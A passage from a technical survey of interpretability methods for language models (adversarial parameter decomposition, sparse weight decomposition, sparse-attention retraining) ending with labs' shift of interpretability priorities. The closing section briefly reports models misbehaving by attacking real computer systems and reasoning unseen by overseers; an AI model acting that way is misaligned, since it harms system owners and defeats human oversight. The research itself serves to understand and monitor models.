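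Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model used 96 subcomponents across the two sentences. Suppressing two subcomponents in the first MLP layer, one active on "obe" and one on "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and left other facts largely unaffected. A similar edit for "Woods" made "golf" less likely, but the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

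Because the text is only two sentences long, most of the model's weights are irrelevant to it, and training can use the spare subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit that the original model does not have. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

### Removing parts in the worst combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in April 2026 by researchers from Goodfire and the research programme MATS, applied parameter decomposition to a complete but small language model. Goodfire argues in its summary that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations behind them. The main change in the paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is to test combinations of removals chosen to do as much damage as possible.

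Two subcomponents that cancel each other show why this matters. Suppose A adds 3 to the logit of `>`, B subtracts 3, and the only other possible token has a logit of 0:

| Subcomponents present | Logit of `>` | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| A only | 3 | 0.95 |
| B only | −3 | 0.05 |

The even guess depends on a balance between A and B, so editing or removing only A would give an unexpected result. A search for the smallest circuit would still leave both out, because removing them together looks harmless. VPD requires the output to stay the same for every combination of removals among the unimportant subcomponents. A and B fail this test, so both count as important.

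Random masks would catch this pair fairly often, but they can miss the same problem when many small effects cancel. Suppose 50 subcomponents each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 subtract 0.1. Setting every strength to a random number between 0 and 1 typically moves the logit by about 0.3. An adversary that removes only the 50 that subtract moves it by 5.

The adversary in VPD is an optimiser that adjusts r to make the masked model's output as different as possible from the original model's. It makes three updates per training step and carries r over to the next batch, because restarting the search for each batch would take too much computation.

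The method trains the subcomponents and the importance function together, using five loss terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the adversary's masks | Makes unimportant subcomponents removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Keeps training from stalling early and protects average performance |
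| Importance minimality | High importances | Limits how many subcomponents each token needs |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Separates unrelated jobs |
| Delta-L2 | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Keeps the sum close to the original |

The fourth term is needed because a single rank-one matrix can sometimes do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent does one job on four tokens in a batch and another on four different tokens. Splitting it in two leaves the total importance at 8, so the importance penalty does not favor the split. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's count by the base-2 logarithm of one plus that count, so splitting lowers it from 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6.

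The fifth term keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights but not exactly equal. For each matrix, VPD puts the difference into an extra component whose importance is always 0, so the adversary can remove it too. This makes training less likely to leave anything useful in that component.

A separate transformer estimates the importances from the original model's activations. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the original model. The subcomponents are made only from weights, but deciding which ones matter on a given token depends on this network and on data.

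Testing every combination also rules out a trivial decomposition. Without this requirement, a method could invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the right output, and mark it as important only on that text. This decomposition would match the model perfectly on the training data without explaining how the model works. If any combination of the other components can be present, the invented ones interfere with each other and make the output wrong.

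However, the adversary can be too strict. The 100 small effects in the example might be interference from circuits that the model is not using on this text. These effects normally cancel, and a person would want to call them unimportant, but an unrestricted adversary could still combine them into a large error. For evaluation, the researchers make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch. Because interference differs from text to text, the adversary then has to find faults that affect many texts at once.

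### Ten thousand subcomponents

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on a subset of The Pile. The researchers left out the embedding and unembedding and decomposed the other 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. Processing a typical token requires 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

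The subcomponents add up to nearly the original model, but keeping only the important ones has a cost. The last column compares each loss with the original model's progress during its own training:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
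| Unimportant subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

Adversarial removal does far more damage, and the damage grows quickly as the search gets longer:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than random guessing, even though the adversary can weaken only what the method marked as unimportant. Because of the interference problem, the researchers do not think a decomposition should withstand an unlimited search, but they expect a better one could withstand much more than this. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

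VPD might find the model's own parts or just one of many workable ways to divide it. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given. The stable count suggests that VPD does not keep splitting subcomponents just because more are available.

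Different random starts, however, produced rather different subcomponents. The researchers matched each subcomponent in one run with the closest one in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case a particular subcomponent is a useful unit of analysis but not the only correct one.

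Commenting on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether VPD depends on each subcomponent mattering on only a few tokens. The reader worried that the circuits most relevant to safety, such as one for deception, might be active much more often. An author replied that VPD can find subcomponents that matter on nearly every token, but would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were always in use.

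### Closing an angle bracket

The researchers traced how the model completes `< u , v`, a mathematical expression that needs a closing `>`. The model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. This model has to track which kind of bracket is open, whereas the sparse model's bracket circuit determines how deeply a list is nested.

To find the circuit, the researchers learned a new set of importances for this one prediction. They penalised the number of important subcomponents and rewarded a high probability of `>` after `v`, under both random and adversarial masks. This left 158 subcomponents. Numbering the layers from 0, the main route has three stages:

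1. **Layer 1 attention brings information from `<` to `v`.** The query at `v` comes from a subcomponent that is important on 97% of all tokens and makes the model attend to recent ones. One of the two key subcomponents at `<` is just as general, and the other responds to punctuation and formatting. Eight value subcomponents at `<` carry the information, including three that are mostly specific to angle brackets.
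2. **Layer 2 attention looks back for the opening bracket.** Its two query subcomponents at `v` depend partly on what layer 1 has brought there. They match keys at `<` that respond to various opening brackets and quotation marks. Nine value subcomponents then carry more information about the bracket to `v`.
3. **The MLPs in layers 2 and 3 raise the logit of `>`.** The two largest direct contributions come from one subcomponent in each layer.

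The researchers checked the route by removing subcomponents from the original model:

| Removed from the original model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The main MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| The main MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| The circuit's layer 1 attention outputs at `v` | 0.015 |
| The circuit's layer 2 attention outputs at `v` | 0.020 |
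| The circuit's layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |

The model's other predictions help show what each stage contributes. Without the layer 2 attention outputs, the probability of `)` rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of `]` from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies which kind. Without the layer 1 outputs, its top prediction is the end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056.

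The exception in layer 3 is a subcomponent whose removal ruins the prediction. The researchers think it mainly keeps later activations at their usual size. Drori suspected that some of the nodes missing from pruned circuits do the same.

None of the circuit's queries seemed to depend on the comma, so the model might also predict `>` after `< u`. In a test, `>` was its top prediction there, with a probability of 0.119. The model did not predict a closing bracket directly after the comma.

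This account is less complete than a list of weights. Each edge in the circuit is an attribution, which combines a gradient with the earlier subcomponent's activation and importance on this prompt. It estimates how strongly one subcomponent influences another on that prompt, but not how the influence would change with a different input. Thousands of nonlinear functions still lie between the subcomponents that write to an MLP's neurons and those that read from them. The researchers also did not try to explain all 158 subcomponents.

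### Fourteen subcomponents or 158

The researchers then repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, requiring only that the model predict `>` when everything outside the circuit was weakened as far as its importance allowed. They found a circuit of 14 subcomponents, about an eleventh the size of the earlier one.

The smaller circuit is easy to follow. Its main path runs from `<` through the layer 0 MLP to the attention in layer 2, and then through the same two MLP subcomponents to `>`. The circuit predicts `>` correctly on its own but fails completely under adversarial masks. The main path also skips the attention in layer 1, without which the original model almost never predicts `>`.

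In a test on the larger circuit, ordinary removal hid this dependence on layer 1, but adversarial masks revealed it. When the researchers removed the layer 1 attention outputs and kept everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability of `>` stayed at about 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 they measured in the original model.

The same thing happened with "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. These are the results for circuits from three kinds of search:

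| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents in the circuit | Probability of "her" under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal only | 6 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 0.443 |

With ordinary removal, the six-part circuit gives "her" a higher probability (0.895) than the full model does. Four of its subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two respond to the verb "lost". All six also appear to matter in the full model. But the circuit omits whatever suppresses competing predictions, and its probability for "her" is so high partly because those predictions are missing too.

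The researchers conclude that most existing methods for finding circuits may have this problem, because they do not test removals against an adversary. The pruning method of Gao and colleagues is one of them, because it replaces every node outside the circuit with its average. That does not make its circuits wrong, since the 14-part circuit comes from a dense model, has a different kind of node, and uses a replacement closer to zero ablation. But a circuit of a dozen nodes with a low loss may contain only the most direct route to an answer and leave out the nodes that support it or suppress the alternatives. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* points to the same risk in weight-sparse models.

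The larger circuits are also imperfect. Even the 150-part circuit loses some accuracy under adversarial masks, so it is missing something. It may also include subcomponents that matter only against an adversary. With a single prompt, the researchers could not make the adversary use the same masks on many texts, so they limited it to subcomponents already important on that prompt. This reduces the interference problem but may not remove it.

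### Changing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has a clear role, a person should be able to change that role by editing the subcomponent. The researchers chose a subcomponent in the layer 2 MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, but not on colons elsewhere. They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit of `o`. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as `:o`.

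The manual edit was compared with a small correction to the same weight matrix, trained using a standard method called LoRA. With 947 examples, LoRA changed the rest of the model's behaviour less than the manual edit did for the same effect on emoticons. With only 10 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but larger ones on other text.

The researchers picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the result does not show how often such edits would work. The result supports their account of when this subcomponent is active, but not of what it originally wrote, since the edit replaced the direction it writes.

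## Carrying sparse connections over to trained dense models

VPD splits a dense model's weights into subcomponents, but each subcomponent can still read from and write to every channel. A person can follow single connections in a weight-sparse model, but that model has to be trained from scratch, with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. Researchers have tried to get sparse connections for an existing model by training a sparse model alongside it, approximating its weight matrices with products of sparse ones, and retraining its attention so that each token reads from very few others.

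### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model to follow the computation of an already trained dense model layer by layer. They place a bridge, made up of an encoder and a decoder, before each attention layer and each MLP layer. The encoder converts the dense model's residual vector into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by AbsTopK. The decoder is a linear map in the other direction. A bridge is therefore a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

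Let d and s be the dense and sparse residual vectors at one bridge, f the encoder, g the decoder, and y the dense model's output probabilities. The sparse model and the bridges train together on four kinds of loss, and the last three are summed over all the bridges:

| Loss term | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The sparse model's own predictions with the real next tokens |
| NMSE(f(d), s) + NMSE(g(s), d) | Translated residual vectors with the real ones, in both directions |
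| KL(y, rest of the sparse model run on f(d)) | The dense model's output with that of a run that starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one |
| KL(y, rest of the dense model run on g(s)) | The dense model's output with that of a run that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one |

NMSE is the mean squared error relative to the size of the target. It is not enough by itself, because a decoder can have a small average error and still lose important information. If the type of quote accounted for 1% of the dense vector's variation, a decoder could drop it and raise the error by only about 0.01. The last term would penalise this decoder, because the dense model could no longer close strings correctly.

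Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense sublayers would give the right output. A four-layer model has eight sublayers, four attention and four MLP, so there are 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on mixtures that switch once from one model to the other.

### Two steering tests

A bridge can turn a change in one sparse channel into a change in the dense model. Suppose the sparse model's quote-type channel is 1 after a double quote and −1 after a single quote, and the decoder maps this channel to the dense model's three residual channels with weights (0.5, 0, −0.3). Going from double to single changes the sparse channel by −2, so the dense change is (−1, 0, 0.6). The researchers multiply this by a steering strength between 0 and 1 and add it to the dense residual vector. They also rescale the bridge weights, because the bridges work on residual vectors before normalisation, while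 the sparse channel is read after it.

They tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model, using a separate sparse model for each task:

- **Quote type.** The prompt contained a double-quoted string. The researchers steered a channel at the input to the last attention layer towards its value for a single-quoted string, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.
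- **Colon or new line.** The prompt ended in `return True`, which calls for a new line. The researchers steered a channel at the input to the last MLP layer towards its value on `while True`. This channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and interpret the second result as a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

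The tests show that two hand-picked sparse channels correspond to directions that influence the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the way the sparse circuit does. The last loss term also trains each decoder to produce vectors from which the dense model can complete its prediction, so steering should work to some extent. A stronger test would be to remove one edge from the sparse circuit, predict the effect on later dense activations, and look for a matching change inside the dense model. It would also help to compare the bridge with a steering vector taken directly from the dense model's activations on the two prompts, since that requires no sparse model.

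Each bridge needs a sparse model to connect to, so bridges still require the compute for sparse training. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this compute by training the sparse model only on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They also propose using coupled dense and sparse models to study superposition and interference weights, because the two models would represent the same information with and without superposition.

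### One dense matrix as two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works directly on the dense model's weights. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) replaces a matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, in which many entries are zero. This creates a set of new units between A and B. Each unit reads from the inputs through one column of A and writes to the outputs through one row of B, so it is a subcomponent with sparse connections at both ends.

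In this invented matrix, four neurons write to four residual channels, and all 16 weights are nonzero:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Two units can do the same work with 12 nonzero weights:

| Unit | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| P | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | (2, 1, −1, 1) |
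| Q | Neuron 3 plus twice neuron 4 | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

If the neurons' activations are (3, 1, 0, 0), P's activation is 2. P writes (4, 2, −2, 2) and Q writes nothing. The original matrix gives the same output. A researcher can now ablate P or Q separately and count the edges each one uses. In a real decomposition, the write vectors contain zeros too, and the product only approximates W.

The method looks for the A and B that minimise

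E‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

where h is a vector of inputs to the matrix and E is the average over a sample of text. The sparsity s is 1 − K divided by the number of entries in W, so the example has a sparsity of 0.25.

Because the squared error is averaged over real inputs, an error in a weight matters more when that weight's input is usually large. Suppose input 1 usually has a size of 10 and input 2 a size of 0.1. An error of 0.1 in a weight from input 1 adds about 1 to the squared error, but an error of 1 in a weight from input 2 adds only about 0.01. The method should therefore use its nonzero weights on input 1.

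No efficient method is known for finding the best A and B, so Yan and colleagues use a solver that Boža and Macko developed for compressing models. It starts from ordinary pruning: one factor is the identity matrix, and the other is a rescaled copy of W with its small entries removed. The solver then improves one factor while holding the other fixed, and alternates between them, for 40 rounds on GPT-2 and 8 on the larger models. Each improvement repeats three steps:

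1. Solve a least-squares problem for the factor, ignoring the limit on nonzero entries.
2. Keep the largest entries and set the rest to zero.
3. Record the difference between these two versions, and use it in the next least-squares problem to pull them together.

At the end, the solver fixes the positions of the nonzero entries and adjusts the remaining values in one factor once more.

### One matrix at a time

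Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP output matrix in each model and compared SWD with transcoders and a version of VPD. They tried to match the methods by how much each replacement raised the model's loss. The table gives the text each method needed and the resulting change in loss, with two transcoder widths per model:

| Model | SWD | Transcoders | Modified VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 tokens, +0.0009 | 2 million, +0.0005 and +0.0010 | 4 million, +0.0009 |
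| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens, +0.0007 | 25 million, +0.0015 and +0.0012 | 17 million, +0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens, −0.0004 | 134 million, +0.0004, and 67 million, +0.0007 | 200 million, +0.0018 |

SWD needs so little text because it already has the matrix it must copy and uses the text only to estimate which inputs are common. The table compares amounts of data, not computing time.

To find a circuit, the researchers scored each unit by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the task's logit difference, counting only positive values. They kept the highest-scoring units and mean-ablated the others. The tasks were choosing a later year, identifying an indirect object, completing a docstring and choosing a pronoun, though they did not test the Qwen models on the first. On every task, SWD needed fewer edges than the other methods, both to preserve the behaviour and to damage it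 by ablation. This remained true when they used zero ablation on GPT-2.

In the zero-ablation test on choosing a later year, SWD at a sparsity of 0.75 preserved the full effect with 12,303 edges, compared with 184,320 for the narrower transcoder. Each transcoder feature for this matrix has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder circuit has 48 features. An SWD unit at this sparsity has 768 edges on average, so the SWD circuit has about 16 units. The SWD circuit is therefore smaller because it has about a third as many units and a fifth as many edges per unit. Counting edges favours SWD by design, since the transcoder's vectors have almost no zeros. SWD at this sparsity also had a larger increase in loss, 0.008.

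These units still have far too many connections to read by hand. At a sparsity of 0.5, an average unit in GPT-2 reads from about 1,340 of the 3,072 neurons and writes to 192 of the 768 channels. By comparison, the four main parts of the string-closing circuit in the sparse code model have 41 edges in total.

The comparison with VPD is also limited. The original version could not match the other methods' loss on one matrix, so Yan and colleagues changed its objective from preserving the model's output to reproducing the matrix's output. Their modified version has no adversary that searches for harmful combinations of removals. They did not test SWD's circuits against such combinations either, so the results do not show which method's circuits are more faithful. The ranking method does avoid the main weakness of learned masks, since it does not search over combinations of ablations.

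Transcoders usually replace a whole MLP layer, and they compare better with SWD when used that way. When Yan and colleagues replaced a full GPT-2 MLP layer, SWD often needed fewer edges to damage a behaviour, but the transcoder was competitive on several measures of sufficiency and on the number of units.

### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2

Small errors in each layer add up across the model. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the original number, and the resulting model had a loss of 3.90. They then trained the nonzero weights on ordinary next-token prediction, keeping their positions fixed, and the loss fell to 3.44. A sparse model of the same dimensions, trained from scratch to have the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45.

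SWD used 20.6 million tokens in total, and the sparse model used 2.88 billion. The SWD figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which is reasonable if the aim is to study GPT-2 anyway. But the extra training optimized for good predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the resulting network may compute its predictions differently from the original. Part of the improvement could also come from adapting to the new text.

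The sparse model was a weaker baseline than the ones Gao and colleagues studied. It kept nearly a third of its weights instead of as few as 1 in 1,000, had no limit on activations, and was a little over halfway through its planned training. The two methods' circuits were about equally good for years and pronouns. For docstrings and indirect objects, ablating the sparse model's circuit did almost no damage. However, that circuit could include only MLP neurons. The docstring circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak found in another model consists entirely of attention heads, so the test may have left out the components that matter.

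### Dense factors and factors without data

Yan and colleagues tested whether a smaller circuit could come from the new units themselves rather than from their sparse connections. They used two controls that split the GPT-2 matrix exactly, without any zeros. One used singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, and the other used random perpendicular write directions. Both reproduced the model's loss almost perfectly but needed more edges than SWD.

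Some of this difference arises simply because every unit in the dense controls has 3,840 edges. Counting units is a fairer test of whether SWD finds better ones. SWD needed fewer units in most cases, but the dense controls were competitive on indirect objects and on mild damage to the docstring task. Sparse connections therefore explain the difference in edges better than they explain any difference in the units' quality.

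SWD can also work from the weights alone, by minimising ‖W − AB‖², which treats all inputs as equally common. At a sparsity of 0.75, this version had a relative error in the weights of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used text. But the version that used text had less effect on the model's loss, because its errors fell on inputs that rarely occur. Yan and colleagues suggest using the data-free version to follow a model's circuits throughout training. That version finds the units without data, but ranking them for a task still requires prompts.

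At a sparsity of 0.375, 3 of these units preserved 96% of the docstring effect, while preserving 99% of the effect for choosing a later year required 256 units. Everything outside this one matrix remained intact, so the 3 units are not a complete docstring circuit, and the result may mean only that the matrix contributes little to docstrings.

### What the SWD units respond to

There is little evidence that people can understand these units. Yan and colleagues applied SWD to the MLP output matrices in all 12 layers of GPT-2 and selected six high-scoring units for the task of choosing a later year. GPT-5.5 labelled each unit from the 20 passages that activated it most. Four labels were about numbers, quantities or measurements, one was about punctuation, and one was about species names.

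The labels fit the task, but the passages came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text. Many of the published excerpts are about lobsters and include shell lengths, publication dates and Latin names. In such text, a unit with no special role in comparing years could also appear to respond to numbers. Labelling low-scoring units from the same passages would show how often this happens.

In another test, the researchers used one unit's read direction to edit the original GPT-2 weights. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the logit of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, with very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. It had smaller side effects than an edit based on a random unit or a LoRA correction, but did worse than an edit that used the prompt's own activations. The researchers had screened eight prompts and many units to find this example.

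Yan and colleagues caution that a different sample of text, starting point or sparsity could produce different units. Their test on Qwen3.5-27B covers only one matrix, so it shows that the solver works on a large matrix but not that the method can explain a large model.

### Attention between very few tokens

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) leave the weights dense and reduce the number of links between tokens. Each link carries information from one token to another through one attention head. In the terms used so far, this is a form of activation sparsity.

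An ordinary softmax gives every earlier token some share of the attention. The new attention layer adds a gate to each link between tokens. The gate opens with probability σ(q·k), where σ is the sigmoid and q·k is the dot product of the query and the key. If it stays closed, no information passes. For example, dot products of 3, −4 and −5 give probabilities of 0.953, 0.018 and 0.007, so the expected number of open gates is 0.98. The remaining shares need not add up to 1, so a head can read nothing.

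The training minimises the expected number of links while keeping the model's loss at or below a target τ:

expected links + λ × (loss − τ)

The multiplier λ automatically falls when the loss is below the target, so training removes more links, and rises when the loss is above the target, until the loss comes back down. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

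| Model | Original loss | Loss after training | Links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

In the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, this leaves fewer than ten links per head on average. OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. Draye and colleagues say the models retained their original loss, but it rose slightly in both because the target losses were set a little above the original.

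They then looked for the smallest set of heads or links that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across the tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals. To copy a string of letters, the retrained GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 in the original. Most of the 9 attended to a single earlier token at a fixed distance, as induction heads do.

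These figures come from ranking the heads separately for each prompt. When the researchers used one ranking for a whole task, the retrained GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to choose a later year. They suspect the retrained model uses different circuits for different examples of this task. If so, each circuit is simpler, but there are more of them to explain.

Sparse attention also made it easier to trace how features in cross-layer transcoders influence one another. Accounting for 90% of a connection between two features took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating one graph of these influences took minutes instead of hours, because closed links have no effect and can be skipped. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original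 GPT-2.

Retraining each model took about two weeks, using one H100 GPU for GPT-2 (around 340 GPU-hours) and eight for OLMo (around 2,700 GPU-hours).

### Cost, fidelity and understandable parts

| | Bridges | Sparse Weight Decomposition | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training a weight-sparse model and its bridges | A few thousand tokens for one matrix, 20.6 million for GPT-2 | About two weeks on one to eight GPUs |
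| Largest model | Four layers | 27 billion parameters, one matrix only | 7 billion parameters |
| Link to the original model | A separate model that imitates it | An approximation of its weights, retrained if every matrix is replaced | The same model after further training |
| Evidence that the parts are understandable | Two channels with clear roles that steer the dense model | Six labelled units and a few hand-picked examples | Clear attention patterns on simple tasks |

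SWD takes by far the least compute, and when it replaces one matrix it stays closest to the original weights, but its parts are the least understood. Bridges take more compute and stay less close to the original model, but their parts are better understood. The circuit behind the quote test resembles the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted in detail, though only two steering tests suggest that the dense model works the same way. Sparse attention is the only one of the three tested across a whole model with billions of parameters. It shows which tokens exchange information, but the weights that determine what they exchange remain dense.

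A simple circuit found in either retrained network may not have existed before retraining, a problem *Circuit Condensation* shares. Draye and colleagues' extra term keeps the outputs similar, but similar outputs do not guarantee similar mechanisms. Researchers could test whether the original model has the same mechanism by using the simpler circuit to predict new errors in that model, as Gao and colleagues did when they found that long lists also mislead dense models.

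### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

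Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, such as by attacking real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems directly.

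These decisions concern where to spend effort and do not test weight-level methods. They do raise the standard for such methods, because a method that needs years of work before it can explain a deployed model will not help with this year's incidents. Bridging a sparse model to a dense one on a single safety-relevant behaviour, as Gao and colleagues propose, would fit the new priorities better than trying to decompose every matrix.
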